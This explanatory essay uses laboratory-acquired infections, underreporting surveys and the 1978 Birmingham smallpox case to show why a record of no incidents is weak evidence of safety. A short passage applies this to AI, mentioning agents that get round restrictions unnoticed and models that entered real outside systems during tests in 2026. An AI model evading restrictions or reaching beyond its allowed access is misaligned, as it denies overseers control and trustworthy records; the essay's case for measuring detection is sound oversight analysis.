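# What laboratory-acquired infections show about claims that no safety incidents have occurred

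## What a record of no incidents can and cannot show

People who work with dangerous microbes sometimes catch the diseases they study, and microbes occasionally escape the laboratory. Laboratories guard against both with equipment, procedures and training. When outsiders ask whether those precautions work, one answer is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models now give similar answers about their own precautions. These are zero-incident claims, meaning claims that a safeguard works, or that an activity is safe, because no incidents are on record.

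A laboratory may honestly announce ten years without an infection. How much we can learn from this depends on how much dangerous work the laboratory did in that time and how likely an infection was to be recorded if one happened, and the announcement alone gives neither figure.

### What counts as an incident

A laboratory-acquired infection is one that a person catches through work in a laboratory. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) also includes infections that can reasonably be assumed to have come from laboratory work. An infection can therefore count even if nobody noticed an accident, such as when a technician falls ill with a strain that only the laboratory holds.

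An exposure is contact with a pathogen that could cause infection, whether or not it does. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Whether a claim of zero incidents rules out both depends on the definition of "incident", which varies. WHO's glossary defines an incident as any occurrence that could expose staff or release a pathogen, whether or not it causes harm, and an accident as one that does cause harm. The Government of Canada's *Canadian biosafety guideline* also counts both accidents and near misses as incidents. Under these definitions, a laboratory could have dozens of incidents in a year and still truthfully report no accidents.

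An escape is the release of a pathogen from a laboratory to people, animals or the environment outside. Escapes can be hard to separate from laboratory-acquired infections, since an infected worker who goes home has carried the pathogen out. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, a review of published reports, that they may have misclassified some events for this reason. Their category of escapes is also wider than the one used here, because four of the 16 they list never got beyond the laboratory's outer barrier.

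Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from 1, the least strict, to 4, the strictest. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* describes level 1 as work, typically on open benches, with well-understood microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus. The 2020 edition of the WHO manual moved away from organising its advice by level because readers had come to believe that a microbe's danger class determines the level of laboratory it needs. WHO argues that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the people who carry it out. A record of no incidents likewise reflects particular procedures carried out by particular people, so it loses much of its value when the work changes.

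### How one needlestick drops out of the record

An incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises it as an incident, reports it, judges that it fits the definition in use, and publishes it. These steps form the recording chain. An invented example shows how an incident can be missed at each step. A technician is injecting mice with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes brucellosis, a long feverish illness, when the needle slips and goes through her glove.

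A laboratory worker may not feel a slight scratch. She then has nothing to report, and if she falls ill a month later, she has no accident to connect the illness with. Even when investigators know that an infection came from a laboratory, they sometimes can't tell how it happened. In about 9 per cent of the 309 infections that Blacksell and colleagues collected, investigators established that infectious material was present but not how it reached the person.

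Or she feels the prick, washes her hand and forgets it. Weeks later, a doctor mistakes her fever for influenza. Where brucellosis is common among livestock, the doctor may diagnose it correctly but attribute it to unpasteurised cheese. The same review warns of such mistakes with any infection that is spreading widely in the community, such as COVID-19 or tuberculosis.

A laboratory may also have no recorded incidents because a worker knew about one and kept quiet. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, give reasons for this silence. Workers expect blame even when they took every proper precaution, laboratories risk reprimands and the loss of funding, and the governments that sponsor the research have reputations to protect. Manheim and Lewis conclude that most of the incidents now known came to light only in retrospect, often because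 another party revealed them.

A laboratory worker may report a needlestick at once, take antibiotics and stay well. A register that counts only infections will omit her exposure, although nobody has concealed anything. Definitions can also exclude real infections. Blacksell and colleagues left out reports of exposures, as well as programmes that test staff blood for antibodies, which would detect infections without symptoms.

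Finally, suppose that she does fall ill, the doctor gets the diagnosis right, and the safety officer informs the regulator. The public may still never learn of the case. Manheim and Lewis note that authorities properly receive many reports that never become public. They compiled 71 events from news stories, books, official documents and journals, and found that a 2019 review of papers in PubMed, an index of the medical literature, contained only three of them. That comparison probably exaggerates how much the review missed, because their list includes biological attacks and infected cattle, which fall outside the scope of a review of laboratory infections. They regard their own list as a lower bound.

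The recording probability is the chance that an incident gets through all five steps. Modest losses at each step multiply. If 80 per cent of incidents get through each step, about a third reach the published count. If 63 per cent do, the share falls to a tenth. This probability also varies with the kind of event, since a death is much harder to overlook than a mild fever, and with the kind of record, since a laboratory's internal log does not depend on the last step. Surveys of laboratories have found many infections that nobody had published.

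### The rule of three

Even if every incident is recorded, a record of no incidents leaves room for some risk. If none of *n* patients had a complication, one can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is at most 3 in *n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues brought it to the attention of surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

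For laboratories it is more natural to start from a rate. Let λ be the average number of incidents per unit of activity, and let N be the activity base, the amount of work during which an incident could have happened, measured for instance in laboratory-years. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, under which the chance of seeing none is

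e^(−λN).

The higher the true rate, the more surprising an empty record becomes. The conventional limit is the rate at which the chance of an empty record has fallen to 5 per cent:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/N.

Eypasch and colleagues reach the same result by counting separate operations. If each operation carries a risk *r*, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a maximum risk close to 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30. Even at 20 operations, 3/*n* gives 15 per cent, while the exact calculation gives 14 per cent.

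The "95 per cent" means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record of no incidents would occur less than one time in twenty. Concluding that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the limit would require further assumptions.

If only a share *p* of incidents reaches the record, recorded incidents arrive at the rate pλ, the chance of an empty record is e^(−pλN), and the upper limit on the true rate becomes 3/(Np). The same empty record over 200 laboratory-years then gives an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5 infections per 100 laboratory-years, if the laboratories record every infection, and 3/20, or 15 per 100 laboratory-years, if they record one in ten.

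An empty record therefore limits only the product of *p*, the probability that an infection is recorded, and λ, the true infection rate. The record alone cannot distinguish few infections from few recorded infections, so *p* has to be estimated from other evidence, such as a test in which someone plants known cases and counts how many the system catches. Without any information about *p*, the record sets no upper limit on the true rate.

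One way round this is to compare two periods in which *p* was the same, since the comparison doesn't require knowing *p*. Suppose a group of laboratories records six infections over 300 laboratory-years, switches to safer needles, and records none over the next 300. If the needles made no difference, each infection was as likely to fall in the second period as in the first, and the chance that all six fell in the first is one in 64, or about 1.6 per cent. That is fairly good evidence for the needles, but *p* may not have stayed the same. If the new needles arrived together with a new penalty for accidents, the infections may have continued while the reports stopped.

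In surgery, a clean record can be weak evidence of safety even when the recording is good. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to well-known published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (Dimick and Welch, 2008) tested whether such records predict lower death rates later. It used data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to identify hospitals where no patient had died after a given high-risk operation from 1997 to 1999, then compared their death rates in 2000 with those of other hospitals. For four of the five operations, the difference was within the margin of error. For the removal of pancreatic cancer,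 the hospitals with no earlier deaths did worse, with 11.2 per cent of patients dying against 8.7 per cent elsewhere.

Deaths are hard to leave out of such data, so missing records are an unlikely explanation. A simpler explanation is that the hospitals with no deaths had handled fewer cases, as MDedge, a medical news service, noted in its headline on the study. A hospital that performs ten pancreatic operations, each with the ordinary 8.7 per cent risk of death, has a 40 per cent chance of having no deaths.

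Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the rule of three is too pessimistic because it ignores what was already known. They use an example from the 1983 paper, in which a standard contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible in scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. Under the rule, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times that of the old one, which few doctors would have thought plausible at the outset. Winkler and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. They start from a belief centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 per cent. After the 167 patients, there is a 95 per cent chance that it is below 0.11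 per cent.

The objection is sound, but when there are no events to count, the result depends mostly on the starting belief. Winkler and colleagues show that even starting beliefs that statisticians regard as neutral give limits ranging from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. A laboratory could justify an optimistic starting belief with long, well-monitored experience of similar work elsewhere, but not with its own clean record, because that would count the same evidence twice.

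They also show why the upper limit should not be used as a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule's upper limit as the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder, while using the average of their revised belief about that rate gave 5.3 per cent. A laboratory that used the upper limit as its past infection rate would make a similar mistake, crediting its next safeguard with an improvement that may not have happened.

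### When a clean record favours the worse laboratory

An empty record can be weak evidence of safety, but it can also be evidence that a laboratory is unsafe. Suppose a hypothetical careful laboratory has 0.05 infections a year and records 90 per cent of them, while a careless one has 0.2 a year and records 5 per cent. Over 20 years, the careless laboratory is more likely to have an empty record.

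| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected infections in 20 years | 1 | 4 |
| Expected recorded infections | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance of an empty record | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Chance, given an empty record, that there were no infections | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The third row comes from the Poisson formula: e^(−0.9) is about 0.41 and e^(−0.2) about 0.82. Bayes' rule then says how an inspector who sees an empty record, and does not know which kind of laboratory kept it, should revise the odds:

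odds of careless after = odds of careless before × (0.82 / 0.41).

The record doubles the odds that the laboratory is careless. An inspector who began at 50 per cent should now put the chance of carelessness at two in three. One who was 80 per cent sure that the laboratory was careful should now be about 67 per cent sure. After 40 years with no recorded incidents, the odds of carelessness would be four times what they were at the start.

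A recorded infection, by contrast, is evidence that a laboratory is careful, because the careful laboratory has a 59 per cent chance of recording at least one in 20 years and the careless laboratory has an 18 per cent chance. An inspector who penalised every entry in the log would therefore penalise the careful laboratory more often.

The gap in recording produces the reversal. The careless laboratory has four times the infections but is only one-eighteenth as likely to record each one. If both recorded 90 per cent, an empty record would favour the careful laboratory by about 15 to 1, as common sense expects. The figures are invented, and bad practice and bad recording need not go together. The worry is still reasonable, because some of the same habits contribute to both. For example, staff who have not been trained to handle a spill have probably not been trained to report one either. A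 strict laboratory can also record badly if it punishes mistakes so severely that its otherwise careful staff stop admitting to them.

### Rare, very large accidents

Most laboratory accidents harm one person or nobody, but a few could harm thousands, and a short clean record is almost no evidence of how rare those are. If such an accident happens once in 1,000 laboratory-years, the chance of getting through 200 laboratory-years without one is 82 per cent. If it happens once in 10,000 laboratory-years, the chance is 98 per cent. The first rate is ten times as dangerous as the second, but 200 clean laboratory-years can hardly distinguish them. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 laboratory-years without such an accident, assuming every such accident would have been recorded.

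This difficulty matters because large accidents can cause nearly all of the total harm. If the once-in-1,000-years accident infects 10,000 people, it causes an average of ten infections per laboratory-year, fifty times the rate at the careless laboratory above. One accident also caused most of the infections in the published record of escapes. Of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues list, one from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019 caused 10,528 infections, about 34 times the 309 laboratory-acquired infections in their review. None of the others is listed with more than 11 human cases. Anyone reviewing the record at the end of 2018 would have concluded that escapes infect a handful of people at most.

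Airlines have the same problem, even though their activity base is far larger than that of laboratories. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of US airline safety data from the 1990s, ranked eight major carriers by passengers' risk of death over three overlapping decades. A different airline came first in each decade, and each of those airlines was in the bottom half in the other two. Fatal crashes were so rare that the order was mostly luck. Pooling the carriers' data did give stable results, such as the large fall in risk between the 1970s and the 1980s. Pooling data from laboratories would help in the same way, but the resulting average would be of limited use for judging any one laboratory.

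Aviation figures give little support for using small incidents, which are plentiful, to gauge the risk of large ones. The same review reports calculations by Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that from 1990 to early 1996 the airlines with more nonfatal incidents and accidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger death. The correlation with that risk was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Better recording at safer airlines cannot easily explain this pattern, because serious accidents are the hardest to leave out and the correlation was strongest for them. The review cautions against taking the result literally, and with so few airlines and crashes it may be noise. Barnett's slides, published by NEXTOR (1997), an aviation research centre, also show that between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000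 US domestic flights doubled while the risk of death per flight fell by a factor of three. At the least, a low count of minor events is poor evidence that a disaster is unlikely, and that claim needs other support, such as direct tests of the barriers meant to prevent one.

### The same claim about AI

Developers, the companies that build AI models, rely on many safeguards that no law requires, and they can easily cite the absence of a known serious incident as evidence that those safeguards are enough. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can run millions of sessions, while a group of laboratories has a few hundred laboratory-years of activity. But sessions of one model are not independent trials, since they share its flaws and often its settings, and a single mistake can affect thousands of them together. Incidents can also go unrecorded. An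 agent that gets round a restriction makes nobody ill, so the event stays unknown until someone reads the logs and understands them. This became a practical matter in 2026, when models from several developers entered real outside systems during tests. If a developer has a million sessions with no recorded incident but would record only one incident in a thousand, the rule of three allows up to 3 incidents per 1,000 sessions, the same limit as for a thousand perfectly observed sessions with no incident.

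## Surveys that found infections nobody had published

In 1950 the American microbiologists S. Edward Sulkin and Robert M. Pike sent a questionnaire to 5,000 laboratories in the United States to find laboratory-acquired infections that had never been reported in medical journals. The laboratories included those of health departments, hospitals, medical and veterinary schools, makers of biological products such as vaccines, and government agencies. Slightly more than half replied. Their survey, published in 1951, counted 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Reitman and Wedum noted in *Microbiological Safety* (1956) that recognised accidents accounted for only 215 of the infections, or 16 per cent, and that the source of most of the others remained unknown.

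By 1976 Pike had collected 3,921 cases, 2,465 of them from the United States. Only 64 per cent had appeared in print, so a reader of the literature could not have known about the other 1,400 or so. Known accidents accounted for 18 per cent of the cases.

The true published share was almost certainly lower than 64 per cent, because Pike's total included only the infections he had heard of. A questionnaire records an infection only if someone in the laboratory recognised it, still remembers it and is willing to report it. Nearly half of the laboratories did not answer in 1950, and they may have had fewer infections to report or more reason to conceal them.

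*Biological Safety in the Animal Laboratory* (Phillips and Jemski, 1963) describes a survey of 102 laboratories in 18 countries, which found 426 infections and 17 deaths over about ten years. Many laboratories had to answer largely from memory, because 73 kept no written records of infections and 92 kept none of accidents. Twenty-five reported no infections, but several of those answers may have meant only that nobody could recall one. Government laboratories averaged 9.6 infections each, and commercial or private ones averaged 3.5. Phillips and Jemski attribute the difference to government laboratories having more people who handled larger volumes of infectious material.

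### Infections without an accident

So many infections may have gone unexplained because nobody had looked hard enough for a cause. Fort Detrick in Maryland, then the centre of the US Army's biological weapons research, had the staff to investigate thoroughly, and they examined 90 laboratory illnesses from 1953 to 1957 on the spot. Wedum, the safety director, reports in *Laboratory Safety in Research With Infectious Aerosols* (1964) that at least 65 per cent still had no known cause after this exhaustive work, compared with 80 to 84 per cent in Sulkin and Pike's survey.

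Phillips and Jemski compared this result with other Fort Detrick figures. The exhaustive investigations found a cause for 35 per cent of infections, barely more than the 33 per cent identified in supervisors' ordinary written reports. Staff could always find the cause of mechanical and chemical injuries that led to lost working time, so the low rate for infections was due to the difficulty of tracing them rather than to poor investigation.

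Experiments at Fort Detrick suggested why. Reitman and Wedum report that staff placed air samplers around a workbench and carried out routine procedures with easily identified test bacteria. Each sampler drew air onto a plate of nutrient jelly, where bacteria grew into visible colonies. Putting a hot wire loop into a flask of culture produced an average of about nine colonies. Opening a tube of freeze-dried culture produced 86, and dropping an ampoule of it on the floor produced about 2,000 in the first ten minutes. Nearly an hour later, air sampled near the broken ampoule still produced hundreds of colonies.

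According to Wedum, ten organisms are enough to infect most unvaccinated people with tularaemia or Q fever, two serious bacterial diseases. A technician could therefore open a tube in the ordinary way, notice nothing and fall ill. Phillips and Jemski caution that such experiments show only possible routes of infection, since the danger also depends on the microbe and on the person who breathes it in. If the explanation is even partly right, a laboratory's normal technique can infect people without anyone recording an accident.

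Fort Detrick was unusually good at noticing and recording infections, but little of what it recorded reached the public. Wedum's figures include people who never went to hospital and people whose infection showed up only on an immune test. According to Manheim and Lewis, three workers died of infections from accidents in 1951, 1959 and 1964, and the deaths became public only when Congress put pressure on the Army towards the end of the Vietnam War. A much later review of medical records, which remain closed to the public, found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969.

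### Did infections really become rarer?

Pike observed in 1976 that recorded infections had fallen in the most recent decade. The fall was steep for some diseases, and 96 per cent of the brucellosis and typhoid cases in his collection dated from before 1955.

*Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium* (Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2015) attributes the apparent decline in infections over half a century to better precautions: greater awareness, worker-protection laws, vaccination, safety cabinets, sealed centrifuges and the end of mouth pipetting, in which workers sucked liquid into a glass tube. Rates from Britain support this explanation. Two surveys of British clinical laboratories, by different researchers, found 62.7 infections per 100,000 person-years in 1988–1989 and 16.2 in 1994–1995. Because these are rates, a change in the number of workers cannot explain the difference,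 although a change in survey method might.

Pike's totals are weaker evidence of a decline because they don't account for how much laboratory work was done. If infections often come to light long after they happen, the totals also undercount the latest decade and make it look safer than it was. Later counts do not all show a decline. Manheim and Lewis cite a literature review that found 143 *Brucella* infections in reports from 1979 to 2004 and, when extended to 2015, 235 more. They regard the overall trend as ambiguous.

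### The anonymous survey in Belgium

Willemarck and colleagues, who worked at Belgium's public health institute, asked about infections between 2007 and 2012. They sent one online questionnaire to safety officers and occupational health practitioners at 206 companies and public institutions, of which 119 took part. They sent another to laboratory staff at 26 institutions that handled microbes known to have infected workers, and 417 of the 873 people invited replied. Both questionnaires were anonymous.

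Respondents described 140 infections. After removing apparent duplicates and cases that did not seem to come from laboratory work, the researchers counted 75 to 94 distinct infections. They gave a range because officers and staff may have described some of the same cases.

The officers and health practitioners named 26 infections and the staff named 68, even though the staff came from far fewer institutions. All but one of the staff's 26 institutions had also taken part in the officers' survey. Evidently the people responsible for preventing infections never heard about many of them, or at least did not mention them.

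Official records contained almost none of the infections. Belgium's Fund for Occupational Diseases had recognised four infections among laboratory workers in the survey period, and the researchers could match only two of them, both tuberculosis, to the survey. A royal decree also required employers to notify the labour ministry of any accident that might have released a dangerous microbe, but the ministry had never received a notification. Most employers may not have known of this duty, since only about 40 per cent of the officers and practitioners did. But four institutions that knew of the decree had also had infections and had not reported them.

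Two matches out of 75 to 94 infections give a 2 to 3 per cent probability that an infection was recorded. This estimate is probably too low. The Fund's list stopped in 2010, two years before the survey period ended, and it contained only cases that someone had submitted and the Fund had accepted. A technician who recovers from a stomach infection in a few days has little reason to apply. Some of the survey's infections may also have come from outside the laboratory, as respondents had proof of a laboratory origin for only about 45 per cent.

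The survey also missed the other two cases on the Fund's list, both infections with Epstein–Barr virus, which causes glandular fever. About half of the invited staff did not reply. The invitations came through the staff's own biosafety officer, which may have discouraged anyone who had hidden an infection from that officer.

Half a century after the Fort Detrick investigations, most infections still could not be traced to a known accident. For 60 per cent of the infections, respondents could not say how the microbe had entered the body. The share was 95 per cent for gut infections and 78 per cent for airborne ones. It was only about 30 per cent for microbes carried in blood, which often enter through a needlestick or cut that the worker feels.

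Staff voluntarily reported about 65 per cent of visible incidents, such as spills and cuts. Two-thirds of the unreported incidents had seemed too minor to mention, and fear or shame played a part in 29 per cent. But when asked to describe their riskiest task, only 13 per cent of staff mentioned the microbe, the activity and the route of infection, so many of those who decided that an incident was minor may not have understood the risks well enough to judge.

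In a 2014 follow-up survey, researchers tried to calculate infection rates, but only 26 of 118 institutions supplied usable data on how much work they had done. Technicians doing research with *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, had 6.3 infections per 1,000 hours of handling. At that rate, someone who handled it full time would catch it about ten times a year, which is implausible as a general risk. A likely reason for the high rate is that the researchers asked about organisms that had already infected someone. If so, the hours would not include work at institutions that had handled *Shigella* for years without an infection.

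### Comparing workers' answers with official forms

People can be wrong about what they reported. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025) compared workers' answers with the files at the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation (Fiocruz), a Brazilian public health research institution. Of the 134 laboratory animal handlers invited, 53 took part, and they described 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019.

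The workers said they had reported 18 of the 29 accidents. The researchers found official forms for 16, so 13 accidents, or 45 per cent, had gone unreported. When asked why they had not reported an accident, eight of 14 workers said it was minor. Two said no protocol existed for treating that kind of accident. Fiocruz later created one for accidents with monkeys.

Scratches and bites made up nine of the 29 accidents that workers recalled, but only four of the 45 on the institute's official forms, where cuts and falls were most common. Lessa and colleagues suggest that cuts and falls send people to a doctor, while workers treat scratches on the spot. The forms therefore under-represented scratches, which can transmit infections when they come from laboratory animals.

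The study is small and depends on volunteers' memories of events up to six years old. It counts accidents of every kind, including burns and crushed fingers, so it isn't direct evidence about infections. The matching is also uncertain, because in one category the researchers list two official forms for a single recalled accident.

*Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* surveyed 116 laboratory workers and covered 2014 and 2015. Of the 89 who had experienced an incident, 56 said they had reported it, and reporting was more common after injuries from sharp objects. But only 25 of the 116 worked where a reporting mechanism existed. At least 31 of the 56 must therefore have reported outside any formal system, perhaps to a supervisor, and their reports may never have been counted.

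For *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, Manheim surveyed biosafety officers, who receive accident reports. Sixty officers completed the questionnaire, which Manheim designed with input from ABSA International, a biosafety association. The officers worked with more than 5,000 laboratory staff and more than 40 laboratories at biosafety level 3. The questions covered reporting standards and requirements, and the likely motives for reporting an accident or keeping quiet.

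This survey can show what the rules are and how officers think people respond to them, but it misses accidents that officers never hear about, and the Belgian results suggest there may be many. Sixty people who chose to answer are also a weak basis for conclusions about laboratories in general, because officers interested in reporting were probably the most likely to take part.

### What reaches the public record

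Blacksell and colleagues searched public sources and found 309 infections worldwide between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. That is about 14 infections a year, while the Belgian survey suggests 15 to 20 a year in Belgium alone.

The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the Belgian one includes infections without symptoms and unproven cases. But counting only the proven cases still leaves roughly seven a year in one small country, which is half the published total for the whole world. Unless Belgian laboratories were far more dangerous than laboratories elsewhere, most laboratory-acquired infections never become public.

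Reviews of published cases also depend heavily on which cases they include. The review by Willemarck and colleagues, by coincidence, also counted 309 infections, but it covered only 2000 to 2012. *Salmonella* and *Brucella* accounted for 253 of them. A few large outbreaks can dominate such a count, so it is a poor measure of how often infections occur in an ordinary laboratory.

Governments also have a diplomatic reason to avoid disclosing cases. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* points out that no country wants to appear on a list of places where laboratory accidents start outbreaks. A country with no published infections may have safe laboratories or few laboratories, or its government may be reluctant to report them.

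### Estimating what every list misses

When two lists cover the same events, the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many events are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked. If a tenth of the new catch is marked, they infer that they marked about a tenth of the lake's fish.

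Suppose that a company doctor and an insurer each keep a list of infections at the same laboratories over the same five years. Each list has 40 infections, and 12 infections appear on both. The doctor's list therefore contains 12 of the insurer's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also contains 30 per cent of all infections, the total is 40 divided by 0.30, or about 133. In general,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of infections on both, and N is the estimated total. The lists contain 68 different infections between them, so about 65 are missing from both.

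The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an infection on one list is no more likely than any other infection to be on the second. This is seldom true of laboratory infections, because a serious illness is more likely than a mild one to appear on any list. The table shows an invented example in which each list includes half of the serious infections and a tenth of the mild ones.

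| | Serious | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections that occurred | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| On the doctor's list | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On the insurer's list | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On both lists | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 40 | 200 | 133 |

The lists look the same as before, but the true total is 240. Most of the infections on both lists are serious, which makes each list seem more complete than it is. Estimating serious and mild infections separately gives the right total here, but only because the lists record severity and each list is equally likely to include any infection of a given severity.

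Lists can also depend on each other directly. If the doctor sends a copy of each report to the insurer, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks towards the number already known. If the doctor and the insurer divide the cases between them, there is almost no overlap and the estimate is far too high. The estimate also misses infections that have no chance of appearing on any list, such as one without symptoms in a laboratory that never tests its staff.

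The formula fails badly when applied to Manheim and Lewis's list of 71 events and the PubMed review by Su and colleagues. Manheim and Lewis attribute three cases to the review, and all three are on their own list, so the formula gives 71 × 3 / 3 = 71, which would mean that the list is complete. But Manheim and Lewis built their list partly from earlier reviews, so a case in one of those reviews was very likely to be on their list too.

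Su and colleagues covered only US workplaces from 2006 to 2015. About 17 of the 71 events are human infections in US laboratories within those dates, and counting only those partly corrects for the difference in scope between the two lists. Three out of 17 is 18 per cent, which is still low but four times the share in the raw comparison.

The two lists in the Fiocruz study suit the formula better. The institute had 45 official forms, the volunteers recalled 29 accidents, and 16 accidents appeared in both. The formula gives 45 × 29 / 16, or about 82 accidents, of which the forms recorded 55 per cent. The real total was probably higher, because people tend to both report and remember their more serious accidents. The formula can't estimate the number of scratches, because none of the five that workers recalled matched an official form.

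The calculation was impossible in Belgium because the reports were anonymous. The promise of anonymity probably led people to report infections they would otherwise have hidden, but it also prevented the researchers from telling which of the officers' 26 cases were among the staff's 68. The overlap could have been anywhere from 0 to 19 cases. To get candid reports and still estimate how many infections are missing, investigators need a way to match cases without revealing names.

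### Why no single rate will do

Several of these studies found that similar shares of incidents had been published or reported. Pike found that 64 per cent of his cases had appeared in print. Belgian staff reported about 65 per cent of visible incidents, 63 per cent of the affected Kenyan workers said that they had reported theirs, and Fiocruz had forms for 55 per cent of recalled accidents. These figures are not enough to conclude that laboratories record roughly three incidents in five.

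The figures are similar only by coincidence, because they cover different events at different stages of recording. Pike's figure is the share of already noticed infections that were published. The Belgian and Kenyan figures concern visible mishaps that workers told someone about, and the Fiocruz figure includes falls. None of them measures the chance that an infection, followed from the moment the microbe enters the body, ends up in a public count. The 2 to 3 per cent from the Belgian compensation list comes closer, but it comes from one country's list over a few years.

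A laboratory with no recorded infections can misjudge its infection rate if it borrows the wrong figure for the probability that an infection is recorded. Over 200 laboratory-years without a recorded infection, a recording probability of 55 per cent gives an upper limit of 2.7 infections per 100 laboratory-years, while a probability of 2.5 per cent gives an upper limit of 60. Laboratories that want to rely on a clean record therefore need to measure their own probability of recording the kind of incident they say has not occurred.

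## Why some escapes were noticed at once and others took years

When an infection stays inside a laboratory, the staff may be the only people who can report it. Once a pathogen escapes, outside doctors and health authorities can notice it too. Whether they connect it with a laboratory depends largely on how much of the same illness is already occurring from other causes. If there is none, a single patient can be enough for them to make the connection.

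### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill on 11 August 1978. One doctor prescribed an antibiotic, and another thought her rash was a reaction to it. A third sent her to hospital on 24 August. That evening Henry Bedson, the virologist in charge of the school's smallpox laboratory, examined fluid from her blisters under an electron microscope and saw the brick-shaped particles of a pox virus. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught smallpox from her and recovered.

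Doctors first visited Parker on 16 August and took eight days to recognise smallpox, but the diagnosis made the likely source obvious. The world's last natural case had occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and Bedson's laboratory was on the floor below Parker's studio. The government appointed a team under the bacteriologist R. A. Shooter to investigate. In *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, Shooter (1980) had no doubt that the virus came from the laboratory. It was indistinguishable from a strain called Abid, which Bedson's staff had received in May and handled on 24 and 25 July.

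Inspectors had twice allowed the laboratory to continue working. In February 1976, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which advised the British government, sent an inspector for half a day. The inspector saw no work in progress in the smallpox room and did not check the laboratory item by item against the safety code, which called for an airlock, shower and changing facilities that the laboratory lacked. The group still recommended approval, partly because its experts cited a long history of safe smallpox work in often worse conditions. That was a zero-incident claim, and nobody told the inspector that a 1966 outbreak might have started in the same laboratory.

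WHO inspectors visited in May 1978 and reported "considerable reservations" about the facility. When WHO asked Bedson to assess the risks, he replied that they "must be minimal", citing the long history of work with smallpox, better containment, vaccination and a decline in his own work. Shooter found that the work had grown. Staff estimated that it had tripled by March 1977, and it increased again, perhaps as much as tenfold, after 22 more strains arrived in May 1978. One of the WHO inspectors nevertheless agreed that the risks were probably minimal. Bedson received WHO's letter with this opinion on 24 August, the day he examined Parker's samples.

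The university's own checks were no better. In 1973 it decided to offer vaccination to people who worked elsewhere in the building, but it did not pursue the plan, and Parker was last vaccinated in 1966. Its committee on dangerous microbes had not met since February 1977. The department's accident records covered injuries but not spills. When someone in the smallpox laboratory dropped a tray of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, staff told Bedson, but the department's safety officers never heard about it and Shooter found no written record.

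Staff told Shooter that they did some of the work on an open bench, with as many as 90 dishes in a session, and walked between rooms in the same gloves and gowns. Investigators released a tracer in the laboratory to see where airborne virus could have gone. Some of the tracer rose through a service duct into a room upstairs where Parker telephoned suppliers several times a day. On 25 July she had placed an unusually large number of orders.

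Shooter thought the duct was the most probable route but could not prove it. Nobody knew of a proven case of smallpox spreading through the air from laboratory cultures, and some experts who had worked with the virus doubted it could. A member of Bedson's department who often went into the outer laboratory had also visited Parker in late July, and might have carried virus on hands or clothes. A more recent suggestion is that Parker herself had gone into the laboratory, though no witness reported this. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university, but magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university took the dismissal to mean that it was in no way at fault. Virus from one patient had been enough to identify the laboratory, but how it escaped is still unexplained.

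### The outbreak in the same building in 1966

The earlier outbreak had also begun with a photographer, who worked in the studio and darkroom that Parker later used. He fell ill on 18 February 1966 with variola minor, a milder form of smallpox. The laboratory downstairs had grown variola minor between 7 and 10 February, which fits the usual incubation period.

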